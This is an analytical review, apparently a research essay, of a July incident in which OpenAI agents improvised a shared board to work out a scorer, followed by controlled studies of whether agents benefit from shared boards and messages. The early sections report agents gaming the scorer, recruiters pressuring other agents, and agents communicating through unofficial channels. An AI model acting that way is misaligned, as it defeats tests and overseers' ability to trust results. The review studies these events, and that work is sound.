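The main coordinator made this systematic by appointing long-running agents as recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to take part. In the best-documented case, a dozen or more agents offered files or corrections to one volunteer. The volunteer's experiment failed in most of its aims, but the volunteer sent back one useful detail after its run had ended.

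Some of this looks like altruism, and the agents often described it that way, but many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing the correct answer by the wrong route. One with a large remaining budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Recruiters could also be pushy, telling one reluctant agent that it had nothing left to lose, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment eventually cancelled its own because it thought the risk to its task was too great. The agents seem to have weighed their own prospects fairly carefully, although their mistaken belief about the scorer made those prospects look worse than they were.

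### Compared with what?

The argument from self-risking experiments doesn't need a control group, because an agent can't observe events after its own run has ended. But the argument rules out only a single agent with a single run. Someone who restarted the same agent many times, and gave each new run the notes from earlier ones, could also learn from runs that failed. The group's advantage would then come from having a record that outlasted its members and enough members to lose a few. As in the two-step problem, a lone agent with a memory and the whole budget might do as well.

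The investigators are much more cautious about the other milestones. They say in a footnote that it is hard to know how difficult some of them were without further experiments, and hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents rather than distracting them. At least three agents appear to have worked out one technique before the agent whose version spread across the board, though the timings are uncertain. The version that spread came with ready-made code and instructions. In this case, the group distributed an ability that individual agents already had.

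The incident also has no isolation control, because nobody ran the same agents on the same tasks without the board. Tens of thousands of agents took the test, and 1,200 of them joined the board. The rest aren't a fair comparison, because OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join if they had harder tasks or used more reasoning. If the participants achieved more than the others, their longer runs might explain it.

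Unequal budgets also weaken the comparison with one long-lived agent. OpenAI writes that the board let agents pool work and computing power and took their capabilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". That may be true, but it combines the effect of talking with the effect of having hundreds of times as much computing power. A better comparison would be between agents with the same task and budget, some of which found the board and some of which didn't. The test created many such duplicates, but no one has published the comparison. Outsiders can't rerun the incident either, because OpenAI has deactivated the main model and restricted access to it.

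### What the investigators could see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their data on the board itself are good. They found the likely author among their transcripts for 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, for most of the analysis. A related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted messages by project but confused two of the main projects so often that the investigators merged the two. Wijk and colleagues warn that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying and may "exaggerate the impressiveness and coordination of agent activities". This matters because their picture of a well-organised group depends largely on Sol's summaries. They also had Sol search every transcript for large joint projects and for team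 structures, the two searches most relevant to what the group could do, but had little time to read the results.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and limited it to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. But it did remove the size of the agents' budgets, so nobody outside the company can compare the group with a single agent given the same resources.

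Critics have objected more broadly that the investigation was not really independent, since the company under scrutiny set the dates and the questions, and could decline to invite the same people again. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. The investigators give 26 June as the formal start, but almost everything they reviewed dates from 7 July or later. They stand by their findings, but acknowledge that they made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to keep companies willing to admit outsiders. The narrow dates also limited what the investigation could show about groups. Agents outside the period rediscovered the board and began signing their messages, and studying them could have shown whether the board's conventions survived a change of members.

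### Why these agents answered

Most of the hard questions that researchers planted on Moltbook got no reply. The July agents were much more responsive, probably because they differed from Moltbook's agents in several ways.

For one thing, the agents had a common goal. An agent with an impossible task needed a general way to pass the test, and anything that worked for one agent was likely to work for all. The investigators had Sol label the motives of 100 agents that joined the intrusion in its busiest hour. Sol found that 97 showed an interest in how the scorer worked, while only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the collective. Nobody checked these labels closely, but they suggest that common interest mattered more than generosity. Some agents had identical tasks and formed teams to work on them.

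An agent that looked at the board might also find notes on its own task, working code or a warning about a dead end. Moltbook's feed had little of this kind.

The July board is weak evidence that any large set of agents will organise itself, because these agents had in effect practised doing so. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It later found that, in rare cases during training, agents had communicated through improvised channels even without the official tool, and that training had reinforced the habit. Agents had begun leaving one another notes in May.

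Two later studies suggest that a less unusual population can take at least the first steps. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports that agents can coordinate through a shared store even if nobody tells them to collaborate or that others use it, and it describes the July board as a case of the same kind. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), adding one line to a configuration file to list a shared board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it. But none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so no agent passed on a key. The experiment reproduced only the beginning of the July incident, when stuck agents asked for help. A group gets further if the agents that need help also have something to give, as many did in July. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues have since built a small laboratory version of the incident that includes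 the missing isolation condition (*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, 2026).

The contrast with Moltbook is also somewhat smaller than it looks, because Moltbook's figures include every ignored post, while the July figures cover only agents that had some contact with the board. They leave out the many thousands that never found it or never looked. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than about 6% of them took part.

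## Five agents with and without a message board

Nobody ran OpenAI's July test again without the message board, so how much the board contributed is still unknown. Eichhorn and colleagues designed a much smaller task that they could run with and without a board, and reported results for thirteen models in November 2026.

Each run uses five copies of one model, which work at the same time in private workspaces. Every copy has to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions. A function takes six numbers between −1 and 1 and returns a single number. Only three of the six inputs affect the result, and the agents don't know which three. One function might be

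sin(0.7x₁² + 0.7x₂²) + tanh(0.7x₂² − 0.7x₃²) + (0.7x₃² + 0.7x₁²)²

An agent learns about a function by choosing inputs and seeing the output. Each such query counts against a fixed allowance, which was eight per function in the main comparison. The agent then submits a program that predicts the function, and the researchers test it on 4,096 new inputs:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + mean squared error)

A perfect program scores 1. The researchers scaled the functions so that a program that always answers zero scores about 0.5. Each agent's stated objective is its own average score, and there is no group reward.

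In the isolation condition, the agents have no contact with each other. In the board condition, they get two extra tools and one extra sentence of instructions saying that a shared message board is available. They aren't told who else might read the board or that all five agents have the same eight functions. Reading and posting don't use up queries. The isolation condition is a true control because the two conditions differ only in the board.

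### Many models posted, three gained

Eichhorn and colleagues ran each model on ten sets of functions, with and without the board, and got these averages:

| Model | Score without the board | Messages per run | Change in score with the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.679 | 35.4 | +0.104 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.652 | 27.7 | +0.113 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.629 | 28.5 | +0.314 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.617 | 4.8 | +0.012 |
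| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.615 | 4.6 | −0.006 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.600 | 6.9 | +0.015 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.583 | 8.2 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.582 | 7.1 | +0.023 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.577 | 0 | +0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.527 | 0 | −0.021 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.504 | 0 | +0.010 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.502 | 1.1 | +0.019 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.443 | 0 | +0.014 |

Stronger models generally posted more. Every model that scored above 0.58 when working alone used the board. Of the five that scored lower, only Gemini 3.8 Flash used it, posting about once per run. But ability is probably not the only factor. Three of the four models that didn't post come from Anthropic, and Argon posted about six times as many messages as Fable and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored almost as well alone.

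Haiku and Sonnet agents never posted, so they couldn't help one another, and the changes in their scores give a measure of the noise. With the board, Haiku's average rose by 0.014 and Sonnet's fell by 0.021. A change of about 0.02 is therefore weak evidence that the board had an effect. Only Argon, Sol and Astra clearly gained. Argon's gain, from 0.629 to 0.943, is very large. If its error were the same on every function, its mean squared error would have fallen from about 0.59 to 0.06.

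Posting did little good because Fable agents rarely read each other's posts. Most checked the board, found it empty, solved the problem alone and posted a summary at the end. With eight queries per function, only two of the fifty Fable agents (4%) read anything a peer had written. With more queries, none did.

### Sharing late and planning early

Astra posted more than Argon but gained only a third as much. After examining the transcripts, the researchers suggest that timing accounted for much of the difference. In one Astra run, the four agents that communicated did not share results until they had spent seven of their eight queries on each function. In an Argon run on the same functions, one agent asked the others to hold their queries. They waited for the results of an initial screening and then ran complementary tests.

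An obvious way to find the three inputs that matter is to query one starting point and then change each of the six inputs in turn, which takes seven queries. If five agents all do this from the same starting point and with the same steps, they use 35 queries to learn seven values. Each has one query left, so the group ends up with at most 7 + 5 = 12 different observations of the function. If one agent does the screening while the others wait, the group has 33 queries left and can end up with 40 different observations.

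Copies of a model may well start at the same point, especially here, because the example code in their instructions queries the point where all six inputs are zero. But the figure of twelve holds only if they duplicate the whole screening, so the real loss was presumably smaller.

The contrast between Astra and Argon comes from one run of each, picked as an illustration. The wording of the messages provides broader support. Instructions to other agents made up 18% of Argon's statements, compared with 9% of Astra's and 8% of Sol's. A language model classified the statements, and the researchers didn't have people label a sample for comparison.

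### Fewer queries, or different functions

Research on people and other animals suggests that individuals learn more from others when learning alone is difficult and when the others face a similar problem. Eichhorn and colleagues tested both ideas on Astra, Sol, Fable, Terra and Luna by varying the number of queries allowed from 4 to 32 and the number of shared functions from zero to eight. They left Argon out of these tests, so the largest gain in the study was measured in only one setting.

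Fable and Terra posted more when they had fewer queries, as the theory predicts. Sol and Astra posted most with 8 or 16 queries, and their scores also improved most with those numbers of queries. With 4 queries, the five agents could have pooled 20 observations of each function, but they mostly asked for general advice and rarely realised that they had the same functions. With 32 queries, the gains largely disappeared. Some agents decided that their own data were sufficient and finished without posting.

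Having the same functions affected how much agents posted mainly after they had read a peer's message. With 16 queries, the five Sol agents together posted between three and four messages before reading any from a peer, whether or not their functions matched. Afterwards, they posted 31.8 more when all the functions were the same and 7.7 more when all were different. In one run with different functions, a Sol agent compared a peer's values with its own, reported that they didn't match, and never posted again.

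The overlap results also suggest that observations may have helped the agents more than advice did. All the functions come from one family, so agents with different functions could still have traded advice about how to fit them, yet Sol and Astra gained most when they had the same functions. The comparison isn't clean, because the researchers measured every gain against isolated agents that had the same functions, even where the agents on the board had different ones.

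### A note in a shared folder

In July, the agents had no official message board and improvised one. To get closer to that situation, Eichhorn and colleagues removed the board and left a folder that all five agents could open. It held one file, in which a fictitious "Agent 006" asked others to share their observations. The instructions didn't mention the folder or any other agents, but they told each agent to explore its whole workspace and read the files in it.

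Sol and Astra wrote messages in every run with four or eight queries. Luna never did, although 149 of its 150 agents found the request. Some Fable agents thought the note was irrelevant or untrustworthy, a reasonable response to an unexplained file from a stranger. When the researchers left the folder empty, no agent tried to communicate. The variant is therefore good evidence that some models will answer a request they find, but it gives no example of an agent starting communication without a request, as one did in July.

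An empty store can be enough under other conditions. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Pekka Abrahamsson and colleagues at Tampere University in Finland gave four agents short sums and a storage space for intermediate results. The instructions described the space as part of the agent's own workspace, but all four agents shared it. Two of the agents each had half of the same problem. In one run, the first had to add up the digits of 861298, the second had to add up the digits of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums. The sums are 34 and 39, so the answer is 1,326, but neither agent had the other's number.

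A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description. Both GPT-6 Astra agents got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in the original version and 47 of 50 in the rebuilt one. When the researchers gave each agent a private store that looked identical, the two agents never both got the right answer in either version.

Much of this depended on one clause telling agents to check their workspace again before submitting. With the clause, an Astra agent read another agent's entry in 50 of 50 runs. Without it, this happened in 1 of 50 runs, in both versions. The agents still looked in the store at the start, when it was empty, but didn't look again after their partner wrote to it. Fable's agents missed one another's posts in much the same way. A similar reminder might have led them to read the board, but Eichhorn and colleagues didn't test one.

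Other models failed at an earlier step. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely saved its half of the calculation, so its partner usually had nothing to find. When the researchers put the missing value in the store beforehand, Sonnet 5 and the three other models they tested used it almost every time.

Astra saved its half in all 50 runs whether the store was shared or private, since it could not tell which it was. These agents seem to have been keeping notes for themselves that happened to be useful to another agent. As with the arithmetic problems on Moltbook, one agent with all the numbers could have found the answer alone, so the joint successes show only that information passed between agents.

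### One agent with forty queries

The same doubt applies to the hidden functions. An isolated agent has eight observations of each function, while five agents on a board can collect up to 40. Since only three inputs matter, eight points are enough to try two values of each in every combination. Three values of each would take 27 points, so 40 observations allow a much better estimate of a smooth function. Part, and possibly all, of the gain could come from having more data.

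The experiment lacks a control in which one agent gets 40 queries per function. If an Argon agent scored 0.943 with that many, the extra data would explain the group's result, whereas a score of 0.8 would mean the group had added something besides data. A further control would separate the effect of the amount of data from that of the choice of queries. Five isolated agents would each collect eight observations, and one fresh agent would receive all 40.

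| Condition | Observations per function | What changes from the row above | Already run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with eight queries | 8 | (starting point) | Yes |
| One agent with the data of five isolated agents | Up to 40 | More data | No |
| One agent with 40 queries of its own | 40 | One agent plans all the queries | No |
| Five agents with a board | Up to 40 | Discussion, and several agents building models | Yes |

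The study's baseline, the average score of five isolated programs, is also lower than the score those programs could achieve if their predictions were pooled. Averaging the five predictions for each input lowers the squared error whenever the programs disagree, as with averaged guesses. The researchers could calculate the pooled score from the programs the agents have already submitted.

There is a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to do well. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) treats the messages *M* that agents send as something computed from the full information *C* that a single agent would have. If *Y* is the correct answer, then

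*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In words, summarising information for a colleague can lose some of it but can't add any. An ideal reasoner with all 40 observations would therefore need no discussion.

Real models are not ideal reasoners, however. A single agent with 40 observations might settle on a poor formula that one of five agents would have avoided. All thirteen models also ran on a low reasoning setting, with a limit of 256,000 output tokens per agent. For a fair comparison, a single agent should get the group's combined limit of 1.28 million tokens as well as all of the group's queries.

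Eichhorn and colleagues came close to running the missing control when they gave isolated Sol and Astra agents 32 queries per function, but they report only how much the board changed those scores, not the scores themselves. If a lone Sol agent with 32 queries beats the 0.765 that Sol's group reached with eight queries each, data would explain most of the gain. The gains disappeared at 32 queries, which fits that explanation, but agents also communicated less when they had that many queries, and fewer than half of the Sol agents read a peer's message.

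The difference between models is the best evidence that more than data was involved. Argon scored lowest of the three models alone, but with the board it finished 0.16 above Astra. Groups of Argon, Sol and Astra could all pool the same number of observations, so the chance to pool data can't explain this by itself. Argon's agents may have wasted fewer queries, or Argon may be better at fitting a function to 40 points, which its score with eight points doesn't measure. In one Argon run, an agent proposed which inputs interact, two others built models of those interactions, and another combined their work with the pooled data. That looks like joint reasoning, but it is only one run. Every group consisted of copies of one model, so Argon's skill at organising other models is untested.

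The 40-query control matters less when no single agent could get all the queries, for example because the agents have different owners with separate allowances.

### When one agent gets the whole budget

Other researchers have run this kind of comparison on different tasks, with conflicting results. *TeamGym* (2026) compares a single agent that has all the information with teams whose members each have only part of it.

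In Khatua, Zhu and colleagues' *CooperBench* (2026), a single agent did better than two agents that could message each other. Each agent in a pair added one feature to the same piece of software, and the researchers merged their code. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pairs succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that wrote both features. Messages reduced the number of conflicting edits but didn't raise the success rate. These models are now old, and the task is hard for a group because splitting the work creates conflicts that the agents then have to resolve.

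In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), agents working as a team did better than agents working independently. Unlike the agents with the hidden functions, the team members were told to share findings, try different approaches and adopt a peer's approach only if it was clearly better. The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules players must work out as they play. The researchers compared a team of five Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents with the best of five independent ones. Averaged over 25 games, the team finished a game in 8.0% of attempts and the independent agents in 2.2%. Matching the team would have taken 33 independent agents.

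Two games account for about 87% of this difference. On LP85, no single agent succeeded in 64 attempts, while the team succeeded in 65% of its attempts. On FT09, the best of five independent agents succeeded 39.9% of the time, while the team always succeeded. The team failed every attempt at 21 of the 25 games.

Park and colleagues also gave one agent five times the usual number of moves, but only on LP85 and SB26, two games where communication had helped. On LP85, this agent reached 10% at most. On SB26, it never finished, while the team finished in 15% of attempts. When the researchers instead divided one agent's allowance among five team members, the team did worse than the single agent.

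Their explanation works like the two-step problem with a shared record, since the whole team can build on a breakthrough as soon as one member makes it. Let *X*ᵢⱼ be the time agent *i* needs for stage *j* of a task. Then

time for the best independent agent = minᵢ Σⱼ *X*ᵢⱼ

time for the team = Σⱼ minᵢ *X*ᵢⱼ

Suppose one agent needs one hour for the first stage and nine for the second, and another needs eight and two. Working separately, each takes ten hours. If they share each result, the first agent finishes stage one in an hour and the other finishes stage two in two more, for a total of three hours.

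This explains why a team beats independent agents, but not why it beats one agent with the whole budget. The researchers' calculations assume that an agent has the same chance of a breakthrough in every hour, however long it has been trying. Under that assumption, one agent with five times as long has the same chance of finishing as a team of five. The long-running agent's failures therefore suggest that real agents get stuck, and that a team helps partly by starting several fresh searches. Restarting one agent several times with its notes might bring the same benefit, but the experiment didn't test this. The team's prompt also included general advice, such as switching approaches after three attempts without improvement, which may have helped even if the agents hadn't communicated.

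The advantage depended on feedback. In the games, an agent knows when it has completed a level, so others can tell which discoveries to copy. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of practical computing tasks, gives less reliable feedback along the way. Teams of two solved 60.7% of its tasks, while pairs of agents working independently solved 62.4%, counting a task as solved if either agent succeeded. Park and colleagues say that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now do well on ARC-AGI-3 alone, so the games were out of reach only for single agents of Sonnet 4.6's generation.

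### When peers have little to add

In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) found no clear advantage for groups over independent agents when both used the same total number of tokens. Agents in the groups each pursued their own reward and could choose to copy from peers. The group total included every agent's tokens, even those used to make discoveries that others later copied.

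In the simpler of the two experiments, ten agents played a game with 25 options, each with a different average payoff, for 100 rounds. Before choosing, an agent could look at a peer's last choice and its payoff. Agents that used a fixed mathematical rule to decide when to copy earned clearly more than agents that used the same kind of rule without copying, so the peers' choices contained useful information. None of the three language models tested gained reliably from looking at peers. GPT-OSS-20B earned 20.7% less over the whole game when it could do so. Its agents usually copied good options, but then the whole group stopped trying others. Agents running on Qwen3-14B sometimes used so many tokens deciding whether to copy that they had none left to make a choice.

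In the other experiment, five agents wrote and revised "skill files", which are instructions that an agent follows when solving a task. At equal cost, groups whose agents could copy one another's files scored 0.14 percentage points higher than independent agents with one model and 0.98 points higher with another, but neither difference was statistically significant. Copying also narrowed the range of revisions the agents explored. By the end, the five files in a GPT-OSS-120B group typically descended from a single early revision, while those of independent agents descended from almost five.

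These results don't necessarily conflict with Argon's, because the models were much weaker and their peers had less to offer. An agent with 100 rounds can try each of 25 options four times by itself, and the agents with skill files all practised on the same 100 examples. Copying could save them effort, but it gave them little they couldn't have found alone. In the experiment with hidden functions, however, an agent that has used its eight queries can get a ninth observation only from another agent.

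The best time to communicate also differed. Jha and colleagues let each agent look at its peers' skill files exactly four times. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, groups that spread these looks over the whole run finished 2.4 percentage points above groups that used them all in the first ten rounds, apparently because their peers had had time to write something worth copying. Argon's agents had a reason to talk early, because they could not recover a query used on a duplicate observation.

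## Research teams with their communication removed or changed

In an ablation, researchers who have built their own team of agents remove one part of the system, such as the message channel, and run it again with everything else unchanged. The difference between the two results is an estimate of what the missing part contributed. Nobody can test Moltbook this way by rerunning it without its comments, or EinsteinArena by rerunning it without its public record of solutions. Statistical methods can also divide credit among agents after a run, but an ablation measures the effect of changing the system.

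Experiments that remove or change a team's communication are only indirect evidence about a population that formed by itself. They can show whether and how agents benefit from one another's results, but not how large the benefit would be on an open platform, because the designers have given their agents a common task and told them to read what the others write. Removing a part can also do more damage than never having had it. If a team relies on one agent to choose its experiments, removing that agent leaves the others with a job the system didn't prepare them for.

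### AutoScientists without discussion

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a team of nine Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that run computational experiments. Three analysts propose experiments and the other six agents carry them out. The agents share the best program so far, a log of every result and a list of dead ends. They also have a forum, where they criticise proposals and divide themselves into smaller teams. When progress stalls, they reopen the discussion and can regroup.

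In one task, the agents improve a program that trains a small language model. Each experiment changes the program, trains the model for five minutes and measures its loss, which here is the number of bits the model needs per byte of unseen text, so lower is better. The original program has a loss of 0.998. The full system reached 0.9777 in 71 experiments. A version without discussion, whose agents could still post proposals and read all the shared results, reached 0.9814 in 50. The share of the improvement that survived is

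(0.998 − 0.9814) ÷ (0.998 − 0.9777) ≈ 82%

Agents could achieve most of the 82% without sharing results. When Gao and colleagues ran six agents that shared neither results nor discussion, the best of them achieved 72% of the full improvement.

| Version | Experiments | Final loss | Share of full improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 71 | 0.9777 | 100% |
| Same starting teams as the full system, no regrouping | about 50 | 0.9794 | 92% |
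| Agents choose their teams, no regrouping | about 50 | 0.9806 | 86% |
| No discussion, shared results kept | 50 | 0.9814 | 82% |
| No analysts | 50 | 0.9817 | 80% |
| Teams fixed in advance by the researchers | 71 | 0.9833 | 72% |
| Six isolated agents | 50 in total | 0.9833 | 72% |

The unequal number of experiments probably matters little. Gao and colleagues report that the full system reached 0.9777 by about experiment 45, although they also describe a run with the same final score in which an important change came at experiment 54.

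Chance is a bigger problem, because each reduced version ran only once. The full system ran three times, ending at 0.9777, 0.9795 and 0.9780, and the comparison uses the best run. Measured against the average of the three, the version without discussion keeps 85% of the improvement. It still did worse than all three full runs, which is moderate evidence that discussion helped. But that version also lost the discussions in which agents regroup, so the comparison can't separate the value of criticism from that of reorganising.

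The smaller differences are weaker evidence. Gao and colleagues take the 0.9794 as a sign that regrouping during a run helps, but one of their full runs ended slightly worse than 0.9794. Sharing results appears to have lowered the loss by 0.0019 compared with isolation. That is about the same as the gap between the best and worst full runs, and the isolated group also lacked analysts.

The teams that the researchers fixed in advance could discuss and share results, but did no better than agents that could do neither. If that wasn't chance, a poor division of labour cancelled out whatever the agents gained from communicating.

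The results of the same ablations differ across three biomedical tasks. One task is to predict whether a drug blocks a heart channel called hERG, another is to infer which cells signal to each other, and the third is to predict how strongly drugs bind to proteins in the blood. Higher scores are better, but each task has its own scale.

| Task | Full system | No discussion, shared results kept | Isolated agents |
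|---|---|---|---|
| hERG blocking | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.853 |
| Cell signalling | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.435 |
| Protein binding | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.784 |

On cell signalling, nearly all the benefit came from sharing results. On the other two tasks, agents that shared results without discussing them scored lower than agents that shared nothing. Gao and colleagues conclude that the parts of their system address different kinds of failure. That may be right, but with one run per ablation, chance could produce much of this pattern. Over three runs on hERG, the full system averaged 0.853, the same as the isolated agents' score.

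### One agent with all the experiments

When fifty experiments are divided among six isolated agents, each gets only about eight. Five of the six found the same first improvement within their first two experiments, so they used some of those eight repeating one another's work. A single agent that gets all fifty is a more demanding comparison.

Gao and colleagues compared the teams with Autoresearch, a single agent that tries one change after another. It reached 0.9790 in 50 experiments, better than any of the reduced teams. The full team beat it by 0.0013, which is within the noise. In a longer run of 83 experiments, the single agent reached 0.9773. The researchers matched the number of experiments but not the number of tokens, and the team used more tokens.

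The team looked better than the single agent once the easy improvements were gone. Starting from the program with a loss of 0.9777, the team accepted seven improvements in 93 experiments and lowered the loss to 0.9730. The single agent, Autoresearch, found none in 100. One of the seven was only a recalibration of the starting score, and each system ran once. But Autoresearch kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values and never tried the change that gave the team its first success.

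A comparison on a protein task is more reliable, because Gao and colleagues ran each system three times from the same starting model. The team's predictions had an average correlation of 0.838 with the measured values, against 0.809 for the single agent, and the team's worst run beat the single agent's best. This is good evidence that the team gets more out of the same number of experiments. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of communication, because the team also had specialised roles and used more tokens.

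Larger teams weren't reliably better. On the language-model task, two agents matched nine. When the agents had to build a model for the protein task from scratch, two agents scored 0.874, nine averaged 0.663 over three runs, and fourteen scored 0.506.

### Keeping the datastore but hiding other agents' messages

*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner ablation. Each agent can publish a short message about a finished piece of work to a shared datastore, search all the messages there, and open a message to see what it builds on. The agents never address one another, and none has a special role.

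The researchers kept the group at four agents and removed communication in two steps. First they made the datastore private, so that each agent could find only its own messages. Then they removed the datastore.

| Benchmark | Shared datastore | Private datastore | No datastore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions (BrowseComp-Plus) | 55.1% | 46.8% | 38.0% |
| Algebra proofs (FATE-M) | 42.0% | 38.0% | 36.0% |
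| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 80.0% | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Contradictions in documentation | 10.0% | 6.6% | 8.1% |

The middle column is useful because its agents had the same tools as the full group and lacked only one another's messages. On the research questions, the shared datastore added 17.1 points over no datastore. Agents gained 8.8 of those points from storing and searching their own notes, and the other 8.3 from reading other agents' work. Comparing only the first and last columns would therefore have made the benefit of interaction look about twice as large as it was. On proofs and software bugs, about two-thirds of the gain came from other agents' messages.

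In the contradictions benchmark, agents had to find twenty planted contradictions in each of sixteen collections of documents, or 320 in total. The full group found about 32, independent agents about 26, and agents with private datastores about 21. Differences this small could easily be chance. The benefit of sharing was clearer in larger groups, which scored 29.4% with sixteen agents and 50.9% with 128.

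The ablation used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. A stronger model may depend less on help from its peers, or may use that help better. Qi and colleagues didn't repeat the two-step ablation with Claude Sonnet 5, but eight Sonnet 5 agents with a shared datastore answered 79.8% of the research questions, compared with 72.0% for four independent agents that used about the same number of tokens.

The researchers also tested a debate system, in which every agent reads every other agent's output. With the small model, going from two debating agents to sixteen increased token use almost ninefold, while accuracy on the research questions stayed between 28% and 32%. Sixteen agents with the datastore reached 65.3%.

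Not every shared record beats conversation. In another system, a group of sixteen agents wrote to one shared text that all of them had to read, and they answered only 26% of the questions. Qi and colleagues' datastore returns a few messages per search, ranked by relevance and by how often later messages have cited them. Without citations in the ranking, the score of an eight-agent group fell from 60.0% to 40.8%, barely above that of four independent agents. Ranking solutions is easier on EinsteinArena's leaderboard because a verifier can do it.

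### Messages compared with finished work

Coding experiments allow a more direct comparison between talking and building on another agent's work. Khatua and colleagues tested pairs of coding agents, which did much worse than a single agent and succeeded no more often when they could send messages than when they could not.

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. They were fairly good at agreeing on where each would edit. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicting edits 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for pairs that didn't. They were worse at agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed the values their code would use. Khatua and colleagues examined fifty failures by hand. In 42%, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other acted as if it hadn't. In another 32%, an agent didn't do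 what it had promised.

These models were from 2025, and *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks as broken. On 47 tasks where the systems being compared ran on the same model, a single agent solved 26 and ordinary pairs solved fewer. Pairs using Relic, a system in which agents turn recurring problems into rules that the software enforces, solved 28. That difference is too small to show that pairs can beat a single agent, but these pairs avoided the drop in performance that usually comes from splitting the work.

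Relic also provides some evidence that a record can help agents that had no contact with the agents that wrote it. New agents passed 25.4% of tests without inherited rules, 34.6% when they could read an earlier group's rules, and 41.2% when the software also enforced them.

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. They gave two agents separate requests that affect the same code. For example, one developer might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters, while another wants it in descending order. Each agent can write a good solution to its own request, but the two solutions may be impossible to merge.

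On tasks with this kind of conflict, one Claude Opus 4.8 agent that had both requests succeeded 62% of the time. Two agents working at the same time without contact succeeded 16% of the time, and messages raised this to between 20% and 32%, depending on the channel. When the agents took turns without exchanging messages, so that the second started from the first one's finished code, they succeeded 54% of the time and used about as many tokens as the agents without contact.

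When one agent finishes its work and hands off to another, the second can fit its work around the first's, and nobody has to merge two versions. But this is slow and would be impractical for hundreds of agents. On tasks where the two requests complement each other, the best form of messaging did as well as a hand-off, at 77%.

Messages seem to have failed partly because the agents used them badly. When each agent also received its partner's request word for word, pairs with a message channel succeeded on 56% of the conflicting tasks. But when agents were shown who had made each earlier edit, they overwrote a predecessor's work in 30% of hand-offs, up from 15%. Mediratta and colleagues found that agents often mistook the edits for failed attempts at their own request.

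### When there are no notes to read

Conversation helps more when agents have no other way to learn what they need to know. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each serve a different person but draw on the same resource. They compared teams that could send messages, teams that could not, and a single coordinator that received everyone's requests.

In one setting, researchers' agents share a nightly budget that is too small for all their jobs. Each agent knows only how important its own user's jobs are. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, the team with messages 30% and the silent team 7%. Messages helped a great deal here but recovered less than half of the value the team lost by dividing the information.

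In another setting, agents book urgent patients into a full clinic, and all of them can read shared patient notes. With four of the five models, teams that could not send messages did as well as or better than teams that could. With Opus 5, teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without messages and 69.5% with them. The notes apparently contained most of what messages could have added.

In a third setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the final order had almost always been sent the request, but the message was in the text it was working from only 47–67% of the time when it placed the order. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, agents honoured the request in 73.1% of these reruns, compared with 45.5%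 of reruns without the rule.

Overall, these experiments favour shared records over conversation, provided that the record contains the right information and agents can find it. An agent can consult a record whenever it needs to, but a message helps only if it arrives before the agent acts and the agent remembers it. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests agents that plan physical tasks together, similarly reports that messages only partly replace a central view of the whole situation. AutoScientists is the main exception, because on its language-model task discussion may have mattered more than shared results.

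### Nobody responsible for the whole

Teams can also fail when the information is available but no agent sees acting on it as its job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked teams to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but doing both was impossible. One agent managed the team and divided the work among eight coders, who couldn't message one another.

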